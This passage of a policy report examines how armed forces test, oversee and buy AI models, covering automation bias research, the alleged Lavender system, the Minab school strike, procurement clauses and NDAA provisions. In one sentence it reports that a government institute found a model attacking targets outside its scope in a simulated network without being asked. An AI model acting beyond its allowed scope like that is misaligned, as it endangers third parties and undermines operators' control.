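In 2025, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon how it had vetted the four companies' models before awarding the contracts. An official replied that the department was "exercising risk management practices" and would assess the risks during prototyping, but declined to say more. Assessing risks after awarding a contract is defensible for a prototype, but Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the official should have plainly promised to work with the companies on testing.

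Before anybody uses the models in operations, Shanahan wants the companies' own test results and wants the government to be able to run its own tests. The government could do much more testing if it had the models' weights, or trained parameters. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights, and pointed to its safety testing, its scores on public leaderboards and an international certificate for managing AI responsibly. Such a certificate covers how a company operates, so it doesn't measure how often Claude misreads an intelligence report. Open-weight models are better suited to testing because testers can keep a fixed copy and examine it for as long as they like.

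Government AI institutes have some of the skills that military testers need. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, sometimes before release. They examine whether a model could help someone carry out a cyber attack or make a biological weapon, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. In 2026 the British institute also found that a model sometimes attacked targets outside its scope in a simulated network without being asked.

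Such work can show that a model is dangerous or easy to manipulate, but not how often it will be wrong about a defence ministry's own data. Neither institute decides whether a military system may enter service. Pistillo and Stix also expect that companies will never publicly release models tailored for classified work, so outside researchers will be unable to examine them. Institute staff with security clearances could use their methods on classified networks, but the armed forces would still have to supply realistic tasks and decide how many failures they can accept.

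## What human oversight can guarantee

Since tests cannot rule out mistakes, armed forces rely on people to catch them. The Pentagon's best-known rule on human involvement, Directive 3000.09, mainly covers weapons that select their own targets. It hardly addresses software that recommends targets to an officer, which is much closer to how armed forces use language models today.

### Directive 3000.09

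The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, as many guided missiles do. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, pointed out that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", though people often describe it as a promise to keep one.

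The 2023 text still does not define "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association notes. American diplomats have defended this vagueness, saying that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that it can mean deciding when, where and why to use a weapon rather than controlling it by hand. By that standard, an officer who sends armed drones into a defined area for an hour may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody approves each strike.

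Three senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the research chief, currently Emil Michael, in the first review and the acquisition chief in the second.

Some weapons are exempt from this review. DefenseScoop (2023) lists systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. Officials can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", as Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes.

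Trump's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed in September, and it is unclear whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

Decision-support systems mostly fall outside the directive because it governs weapons. A Tomahawk missile that flies to coordinates an officer has approved is not an autonomous weapon, even if software proposed the target, ranked it and suggested the missile. The directive also exempts cyber weapons, so it would not cover an AI agent that breaks into a network. Drawing the line at weapons makes some sense, since a rule for everything that informs a strike would cover maps and spreadsheets. But this distinction, like Anthropic's similar one, matters only if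 the officer actually makes the decision.

The Pentagon has guidance on targeting software but does not make the current version public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring"; at present, a person initiates them. It also warns against over-reliance on AI and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

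### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own evidence. It leads people to follow bad advice from the machine (errors of commission) and to miss problems because the machine raised no alarm (errors of omission).

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students fly a simulated aircraft and watch its gauges, which the students knew were always right. Half the students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students without an aid who faced the same events. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, most students followed it anyway.

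Experts do better than students, but by less than one would hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

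The largest study with a military theme is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024). Horowitz had overseen the Pentagon's 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09. The two recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received a suggestion from a human analyst and some from an AI system, which the researchers described as more competent to some participants than to others. Participants could then change their answers.

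In a survey of the public, people with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to take its advice. Those with a little more knowledge trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. People's willingness to defer also depended on how hard the task was and how competent the adviser was supposed to be. Because the survey covered the general public, it doesn't show how often a trained targeting officer would defer. It does suggest that a short introduction to AI could make some users worse reviewers, which would be a problem for a department that wants its whole workforce to use AI.

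### Thirty errors or sixty

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors lets 30 through. Under time pressure, the same reviewer may catch only 40% and let 60 through. If the reviewer approves every correct recommendation, the share of approved recommendations that are wrong rises from about 3% to about 6%. The radiologists' results suggest that 40% is not an especially pessimistic assumption.

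Speed does more damage when it also increases the number of targets staff must review. Before the software arrived, the same staff might have reviewed 100 targets a day with the same error rate. They would have caught seven of the ten errors and missed three. With 1,000 targets a day and less time for each, they miss 60, twenty times as many.

Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two miss different errors. Two independent reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would together miss nine out of 100. But if 20 of those 100 errors come from an outdated database that both reviewers consult, neither can catch them, so at least 20 remain however careful the reviewers are.

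### Lavender

Israeli intelligence officers attributed the same 10% error rate to Lavender, a system they said the army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. +972 Magazine and Local Call published the account in April 2024, citing six unnamed officers. The officers said Lavender scored people on how closely they resembled known militants and at one point had marked as many as 37,000. A check of several hundred names reportedly found it right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

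The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and that analysts had to verify every target independently.

Both sides therefore accept that the army had a tool for combining intelligence about suspected militants. At a public conference in 2023, the head of an AI centre in Unit 8200 also described how Israeli intelligence had used machine learning to look for such people. The error rate, the 20 seconds and the officers' routine deference to the system remain allegations. Nobody outside has inspected the system or its logs. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) complains of the same lack of information about Gospel, another Israeli targeting system, whose inputs the public can only guess at.

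If the officers' figures are right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and about 3,700 of those people were not militants. Checking a target's sex would have caught almost none of these errors, since an innocent man would also pass. The published accounts describe a scoring system rather than a chatbot and do not show that it involved a language model.

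### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show it walled off by 2017, with a football pitch and play markings visible in 2018. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to call the attack a war crime. As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

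Anonymous officials supplied most of what is known about the cause. They described an internal Pentagon inquiry whose report, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold back until after the elections. The officials told Bloomberg that:

- The main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a separate system that was not connected to it.
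- The order to hit more than 1,000 targets in a day shortened the time for checking them. Maven condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes.
- Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. The team at Central Command, which carried out the strike, had gone from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site.
- Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why.

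Sources who spoke to Semafor in March blamed people, not AI, for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that human reviewers normally recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. He argues that AI would probably have avoided the error, since an internet search could have revealed the school.

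These accounts are compatible, because the software could have contributed to the mistake without being its source. If staff relied on Maven to flag old intelligence, and it had no such function, they made an error of omission much like that of the students who stopped watching their gauges. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. Outsiders cannot judge how much over-reliance mattered until the Pentagon publishes its report.

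No public evidence shows that a language model played a role in the Minab strike, although one could have summarised a file on the compound and repeated its outdated label. Central Command reportedly used Claude during the Iran campaign, including for "target identification", and Claude summarised documents inside Maven. But the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that this attack did not necessarily involve the Claude-powered tools. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot had apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, according to The Intercept.

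### Making the review real

Reviewers need enough time, and how they use it matters just as much. At 20 seconds each, one person can approve 1,000 recommendations in under six hours. At five minutes each, the same work takes 83 hours, or about ten people for a day. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked about 200 people to improve the nutrition of meals with an AI's help. Participants followed wrong advice less often when they had to wait for it, or commit to their own answer before seeing it, than when it simply came with an explanation. They also liked the designs that worked better least, so an army that chooses a design by user preference may well choose one that catches fewer errors.

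Checking independent sources would probably have helped most at Minab, because rereading the database, for however long, would only have repeated its error. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to check. A second officer at the same screen may not add much. When Skitka and colleagues repeated their flight experiment with two-person crews, the crews made about as many errors as individuals.

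Kreps wants each AI-assisted recommendation to carry a record of the time, the model version and the evidence behind it, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision. These records cannot help people already killed by a mistaken strike, but an army needs them to learn what share of errors its reviewers catch. It could measure that share directly by planting false targets in exercises, as airports test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. If reviewers caught 70 of 100 planted errors, the true rate would probably be between about 60% and 80%. Neither the Pentagon nor Israel has published such a figure.

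A reviewer also needs the authority to stop a strike. At Minab, the civilian-harm specialists lacked this authority because nobody had to consult them. There is little direct evidence on this measure. In another experiment by Skitka and colleagues, participants made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An officer who answers only for the number of targets approved has an incentive to put volume ahead of accuracy.

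The evidence on training is mixed. Warning participants about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, which Minab seems to illustrate. Training also has to cover the reverse mistake of failing to rely on a system that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending to attack. Kreps attributes the disaster partly to insufficient preparation and proposes giving several units the same inputs in exercises to see where their responses differ.

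She also suggests that a high confidence score could authorise immediate action, with human review only for medium scores. That would save time, but it is risky when the data is wrong. Software that relied on the old database might have produced a very high score for Minab.

All these measures take time, and armies bought the software for its speed. That is a strong objection when a missile is minutes away or a mobile launcher is about to fire, because a slow review can get one's own troops killed. American planners also wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, which meant hitting many targets at once. The objection is much weaker for fixed sites such as the Minab compound, which had been identified years before the war. Reviewing each of 1,000 buildings for an extra half-hour would take 500 hours, which a dozen people could finish in little more than a week. Automated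 comparisons with public maps would take far less time. A commander who lacks the staff and the time for these checks must either strike fewer buildings on the first day or accept that more errors will go unchecked.

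## What governments can require when they buy

When a defence ministry buys software, it can require much of what its reviewers need, such as records of each recommendation and warnings about old data. Legal reviews of weapons assess whether an army may lawfully use a system. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) argues that procurement, the process by which armed forces acquire goods and services, can influence how a company designs the system.

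The terms a government sets can also spread to other customers. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer and that its requirements can become de facto rules outside the military. For example, a developer that builds a way to freeze a model version for the Pentagon can offer it to hospitals at little extra cost.

### SIPRI's study of military AI procurement

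In February 2026, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how states buy military AI. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) reviewed policy documents, public statements and research, held a closed workshop, and interviewed officials and other experts. They looked most closely at Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom, but do not present these countries as typical.

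All three countries are trying to buy faster. Ukrainian units can order directly from an online marketplace of more than 1,000 products. These reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review, though outsiders know little about it. The Pentagon's Replicator initiative of 2023 aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Britain has capped its digital programmes at three years and prefers to buy a basic version first and improve it in service. It is also piloting an AI Model Arena, which scores models against the defence ministry's own benchmarks.

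Goussac and Boulanin found that states save time by working more closely with suppliers, buying in repeated small steps, and trying new ways to check that a system is lawful and reliable. They argue that states' existing legal duties and political commitments require a buyer to ask whether it needs AI for the task, to be able to test a supplier's claims independently, and to make clear who is responsible for each decision. Faster procurement can help buyers meet these requirements. Early talks with a supplier may reveal that a simpler tool would do, though they also give the supplier a chance to shape what the army thinks it needs.

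The study recommends that states write their commitments on responsible AI into their procurement rules, publish what they expect of suppliers, and discuss procurement in international talks on military AI. Publishing expectations is probably the most useful of the three, because Goussac and Boulanin want the expectations to include acceptable error rates and test protocols, and a company can design a product to meet a specified error rate.

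Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how states apply their commitments in accelerated purchases, and they did not measure whether any contract term made a system more reliable. They also excluded logistics, personnel and other support functions, reasoning that most of these don't raise the same concerns under international law. The study therefore leaves out much of what Pentagon staff do with Gemini and ChatGPT.

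### A purchase in seven steps

American civilian agencies now have standard wording for some of the terms a military buyer would want. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, issued a contract clause on language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) summarises the clause. It applies to GSA's purchases, so it would not cover an agreement the Pentagon makes on its own, but it shows what companies may have to accept.

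1. Stating the need. The buyer writes down the task, the conditions and the number of errors it can accept before it looks at products. Testers can check whether a tool summarises English logistics reports of up to 50 pages. They could hardly check whether it will "enhance military decision making", one of the aims that The Intercept found in the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts.

2. Choosing the supplier. Each bidder documents its model's limits, including the data and languages it has tested, the faults it knows of and the requests the model will decline. If a supplier hides a known fault, the buyer then has written evidence against it. An integrator can pass on only what the developer tells it, so the buyer should require the integrator to obtain the same information from the developer.

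3. Acceptance tests. The buyer's testers get access to the exact version that will enter service, and payment depends on the result. They should keep some test material secret. The July 2025 contracts let the Pentagon give companies benchmark datasets, which help a developer to improve its model but are much less useful as a test once the developer has trained on them.

4. Conditions of use. The contract lists the tasks that the tests covered, and any new task needs a new test. This differs from a supplier's red line because the buyer can extend the list itself.

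5. Monitoring. Logs record each input and output, the model version and what the user did next. The supplier also reports incidents. Under the GSA clause, a contractor has 72 hours to report an incident that affects government data and must send daily updates until it is resolved. An independent auditor, who works for neither the company nor the programme office, compares the logs with what both have claimed.

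6. Updates. The buyer receives a fixed version and retests any replacement before installing it. It also has the right to roll back, meaning to return to the earlier version. The GSA clause requires 30 days' written notice before a contractor replaces a model. If the developer retires the model, though, the contractor need only pass on the news within five business days and make its best efforts to provide access to the successor. A right to a fixed version is therefore worth little unless somebody has promised to keep that version running.

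7. Exit. The buyer can change supplier without losing its data or stopping work. The GSA clause requires contractors to support the export of government data in open or standard formats. Wei and Shu would also convert every model's output into a common format, so that the rest of the software does not depend on one company's product. They propose a simple test of whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

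Rolling back matters most when a bad update gets through testing. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and an update raises its error rate from 1% to 3%, adding 20 errors a day. The update causes 600 extra errors if the supplier takes 30 days to produce a fix, but no more than 20 if the buyer restores the old version within a day. Freezing a version also keeps its known faults and security holes, so the contract needs a faster procedure for urgent repairs.

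The Pentagon issued its own templates on 20 October to implement Trump's order against "woke AI", which requires language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, buyers may ask for documentation and a way to report bad outputs, and for riskier uses they may also ask about training, evaluations and safeguards. A supplier has 15 business days to respond to a written notice of a suspected violation.

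A template for truthful answers could help with reliability, since a false statement about a depot is a factual error regardless of politics. But a system making 1,000 recommendations a day would make another 21,000 in 15 business days, which is three weeks. It is also unclear whether the templates apply to classified military systems. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) notes that the underlying memo from the White House budget office exempts national security systems and only encourages agencies to apply it to them.

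### Fast-track agreements

The legal route a buyer chooses partly determines how many of these terms it can get. Washington Technology describes the main American routes. When an agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, it starts from the seller's standard terms, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main contracting rulebook, limits what the agency can add. If it buys AI as an extra feature of existing office software, it may have to reopen the whole software deal to change the AI terms. A fully negotiated contract gives the agency the most room under the FAR to demand transparency and other protections, but it takes longer, so agencies in a hurry tend to avoid it.

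The Pentagon made its July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI through "other transaction" agreements, which are contracts outside the FAR that it uses for research, prototypes and some production. They can be very fast. Replicator used them to compress a process that usually takes several years into 18 to 24 months.

A FAR contract comes with default clauses and a statutory process for disputes, during which the contractor normally has to keep working and can seek money later. Tillipman explains that an other transaction agreement has none of this unless the parties write it in. These omissions make the agreements faster, but if the Pentagon's negotiators forget to ask for logs, or for the supplier to keep working during a dispute, no default rule requires either.

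The same freedom would let a careful buyer write all seven steps into a short agreement, but this route demands more of the officials who use it. *Governance as a “Blocker”* warns that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the Pentagon's acquisition workforce just as Hegseth's January memorandum gives officials more power to waive requirements.

Congress may make the work harder. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, Gledhill criticised a defence policy bill that would have cut back two ordinary safeguards: the cost data that companies must disclose and the testing of whether a product does what its maker promised.

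If the Pentagon buys through an integrator such as Palantir, which in turn licenses a model from OpenAI, its right to a fixed version may depend on an agreement between the two companies that the Pentagon never signed. The GSA clause deals with this by making contractors pass certain duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. It also holds contractors responsible for models they don't control, which gives them a strong reason to obtain the information they need.

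### Two specimen contracts

The right contract terms depend on how much harm an error could do. In one hypothetical purchase, an office buys a tool that summarises 500 unclassified reports a day. In another, a targeting cell buys an aid in which a vision model marks missile launchers in satellite images and a language model adds information about each site from written reports.

| Term | Document summariser | Target-identification aid |
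|---|---|---|
| Stated need | Summaries of English reports of up to 50 pages | Launchers in images of four named kinds of terrain, for an analyst to confirm |
| Documented limits | Standard documentation and known faults | Results for each terrain, sensor and type of weather, with untested conditions listed |
| Acceptance test | At most two serious errors in 630 summaries | In each terrain, no civilian object marked in 3,000 images, and at least 90% of real launchers found |
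| Conditions of use | No summaries in target files | No strike on the software's output alone; new test for any other kind of target |
| Updates | Supplier may update after notice and a short automated test | Fixed version, full retest, old version ready within an hour |
| Logs | Kept for 90 days | Image, sources, version and analyst's decision, kept for at least five years |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours; buyer may suspend use at once |
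| Independent audit | Yearly check of a sample | Testers with security clearances, before service and every year |
| Exit | Export of data | Second supplier's model connected and tested |

If the summariser makes two serious errors in 630 summaries, the buyer can be 95% confident that its serious error rate is below about 1%. That would mean up to five serious errors a day, which an office can tolerate if staff can open the original report.

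A full retest after every update would probably waste the office's time. Marking 630 summaries at five minutes each takes 52.5 hours. Even if an update doubled the error rate and each extra error wasted 15 minutes of someone's time, the office would lose 1.25 hours a day, so the retest would take 42 working days to save as much time as it used. A short automated test and a button for reporting errors make more sense.

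The contract has to require separate test results for each terrain, because an average can hide the targeting aid's weakness in one of them. If the buyer tested it on 12,000 images but only 300 showed cities, a perfect score would still be compatible with an error rate of 1 in 100 on city images. The contract also has to require that the aid finds real launchers, since software that marks nothing would never mistake a civilian lorry for one.

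Preparing such a test takes a lot of analysts' time. If an analyst needs ten minutes to label each image, 12,000 images take 2,000 hours. Software can then rerun the test on every new version in much less time, so the buyer can reasonably require a full retest of the vision model before each update, though someone would still have to read the language model's paragraphs.

The contract for the aid should require it to display the date of every record it relies on, because an old database entry apparently led to the strike on the school in Minab. The contract should also require that supervisors be able to plant false targets to test the analysts. Ninety days of logs would be too few here, since the Pentagon still had not published its inquiry more than six months after Minab.

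The ban on putting summaries in target files is needed because, if staff like the summariser, somebody in the targeting cell will want to use it. A tool that met a 1% standard on office reports would then start to influence strikes without any further test. The supplier cannot see this happening on a classified network, so the buyer has to enforce the ban itself.

### Lock-in, secrecy and the buyer's own wishes

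A buyer can insist on terms only if it can walk away from the deal. Few companies make frontier models, and even fewer have them running on classified networks. Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in late October, in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude, although officials and Palantir say the replacements work well.

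Lock-in, which makes replacing a supplier slow or costly, is partly a matter of money. To use invented dollar figures, suppose it costs $10 million a year to keep a second model connected, tested and familiar to users, and each month of disruption costs $30 million in lost work. Suppose also that having the second model cuts the disruption from losing the first supplier from seven months, about as long as the Pentagon took to replace Claude, to one. The second model then saves $180 million whenever a supplier leaves, so it is worth having if the chance of losing the supplier in a given year is above about 6%. After the events of 2026, a defence ministry could hardly put the chance much lower than that for a system it depends on.

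A second supplier doesn't protect against faults that both suppliers' models share. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so two models may both repeat a falsehood planted in it. The buyer also needs a way to do the work without either model, even if it is slower.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the terms. The contract papers that The Intercept obtained list deliverables the Pentagon added as the projects grew, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Trade secrets can also limit what the buyer learns. A June draft of the GSA clause exempted trade secrets from its documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An auditor with a security clearance and a duty of confidentiality could see both kinds of secret, though the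 public would still have to trust the auditor's findings.

A harder problem is a buyer that wants fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon does under Hegseth's January memorandum. An audit right does nothing if the official who holds it never uses it. The supplier may not object either. Washington Technology argues that after the government punished Anthropic, companies afraid to negotiate will not push back, even on terms that serve neither side well.

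Some contract terms protect the public better than others. Even a defence secretary who dislikes every limit on lawful use wants software that identifies targets correctly, so a test for accuracy benefits both the government and the public. But the two may disagree about whether to profile citizens, and citizens cannot enforce a contract they did not sign. Procurement is therefore a better tool for making models reliable than for deciding what the military may use them for.

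### Do heavy terms drive companies away?

Companies can also refuse to sell if the terms are too burdensome. The best research on this is *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), a doctoral thesis by Andrew Bowne, a lawyer serving in the US armed forces. Bowne surveyed decision-makers at AI firms about the Pentagon as a customer, then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their answers.

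The firms found the Pentagon attractive despite its contracts. They preferred collaborative, flexible agreements that were quick to award and let them improve a product in stages. They disliked fixed requirements and rules not found in the commercial market. Bowne concludes that contract law and procurement practice are among the biggest obstacles to attracting these firms. He recommends that the Pentagon train its staff to use other transaction agreements and that Congress expand the power to make them.

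Bowne's findings are evidence against contracts that prescribe every step of development, but much weaker evidence against contracts that set an error rate and let the supplier decide how to meet it. Firms that like to improve a product in stages may still dislike waiting for a retest each time. But Bowne asked what firms prefer, and a firm that prefers looser terms may accept stricter ones for enough money. His thesis dates from February 2023, before today's frontier developers had sold much to the Pentagon.

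The March draft of the GSA clause would have banned AI components from foreign companies and given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". After industry objected, GSA dropped the ban and narrowed the licence. The final version also exempts products in which a language model is only incidental (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026). Companies must still give notice of changes, report incidents and let agencies take their data elsewhere. The clause has been in force for only about a month, so nobody can yet tell whether it will make companies stop bidding.

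PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed several of GSA's revisions in August but called the duties that would pass down to developers of open-weight models unworkable. The objection is fair, because a company that publishes its model for anyone to download may have no contract with the integrator that uses it, and may not know that the integrator exists. The integrator would have to do the testing and keep the fixed copy itself, which it can do because the model's files are published.

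PSC also asked for a phased introduction and lighter compliance burdens. Fixed compliance costs are hardest on small firms. If meeting the terms costs $2 million regardless of contract size, that is 1% of a $200 million contract and 40% of a $5 million one. Demanding terms could therefore leave the buyer with only the largest suppliers, which would increase the lock-in that some of the terms are meant to prevent.

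A defence ministry can avoid much of this by paying for the expensive parts itself. It can label the test images, run the tests and store the logs on its own servers, and ask the supplier only for access, honest documentation and a promise to keep old versions running. A small company could afford those terms. The ministry would spend more and would need to hire testers, while the Pentagon has been cutting its own.

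## What legislatures and courts can require

A legislature can impose limits on a defence ministry that the ministry would not willingly accept in a contract. In the United States, Congress usually does this through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), an annual law that authorises military spending and sets policy for the Pentagon. The money comes from separate appropriations acts, as Goss notes in *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*. But Congress has passed an NDAA for 65 years in a row, so legislators attach measures to it that might never pass alone. According to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT has happened this way.

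### Why a statute is harder to change

A defence secretary can change a directive with a signature, and the Pentagon and a supplier can change their contract whenever both agree. To change a statute, both houses of Congress have to pass another one, and either the president has to sign it or two-thirds of each house have to override a veto.

Whether a requirement is in statute matters more now that Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements. If Congress copied Directive 3000.09 into law word for word, the board could no longer waive the directive's requirements, even though the Pentagon would have no new duties.

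A statute also changes what "any lawful use" means. If Congress prohibited the Pentagon from profiling Americans with data it had bought, every contract with that clause would stop permitting the practice the day the law took effect.

A statute constrains the Pentagon more when it bans a product than when it orders the Pentagon to write a policy. Congress sometimes bans a company's products outright, as it did with the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE in the fiscal 2019 National Defense Authorization Act. Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 act similarly prohibits the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek or from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, though the defence secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026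 National Defense Authorization Act*. More often, Congress tells the Pentagon to write a policy and lets the officials who will be bound by it decide its content.

### The fiscal 2026 act

Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act on 18 December 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of which aim to speed up adoption. These are the main ones on oversight:

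| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Notify the defence committees when it waives Directive 3000.09 | 30 days after each waiver |
| 1512 | Write a security policy for its AI systems, then report on threats | Mid-June and 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Develop security standards for contractors that build or host AI | Progress update by 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Create a common way to assess AI models, then assess the major systems | 1 June 2027 and 1 January 2028 |
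| 1534 | Set up a task force on isolated environments for trying out AI | 1 April 2026 |
| 1535 | Set up a committee on advanced AI, which reports to Congress | 1 April 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

Section 1533 matters most for reliability. It required the Pentagon to create a team by 1 June 2026 under its chief digital and AI officer. The team must write a framework covering performance standards, documentation, test procedures, security and ethical principles. It must also match the level of assessment to the risk of the final use. The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), also requires the team to set procedures for using other agencies' assessments, which might let the Pentagon draw on the Commerce Department's tests of frontier models.

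Congress did not say how well a model must perform. Nothing in the section would stop the team from accepting a targeting aid that is wrong one time in ten, provided it wrote that standard down. Basumallik and colleagues acknowledge that a number fixed in law may soon be out of date, but they think Congress could have defined terms such as "governance structures".

The duty to assess covers only "major" systems. Among other conditions, a major system must have at least 500 users a year, and systems still in research or testing do not count. Maven easily passes that threshold. But a specialised tool shared by ten headquarters, each with a targeting cell of 20 people, would have only 200 users and escape the mandatory assessment, even if it influenced more strikes than any other program. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users.

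The timetable is also slow. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of release, but the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess the major systems it uses. If suppliers together release twelve new versions a year, 24 will appear between the act's signing and that deadline. Programme managers have to satisfy both the 30-day rule and the act's binding requirements, which *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy officer's guide for these managers, describes as arriving at the same time.

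Outsiders can hardly tell whether the Pentagon has complied. By 30 June, three months after the deadline for creating the committee on advanced AI, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed. The Pentagon may have created it without saying so, since the act doesn't require an announcement. In March, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had asked for a staff briefing on the committee. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of setting up the team on model assessment, but it doesn't have to tell the public. In one of its drafts for the next bill, the House Armed Services Committee asked for a report on the Pentagon's plan for an AI institute under section 224 of the 2026 act, so its members may not have seen a plan. The deadlines for the framework and the model assessments have not yet passed.

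### The House and Senate texts for fiscal 2027

The House text mostly instructs the Pentagon to write new rules. Section 1513 would give it a year to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, as JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports. The updated policies would cover decision-support systems such as Maven, which Directive 3000.09 largely does not. They would also have to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. Other sections would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

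The Senate committee's text sets more of the rules itself. It keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the systems it covers would have to:

- let operators supervise them and intervene or stop them
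- include fail-safes that allow manual control
- send operators enough data to monitor them
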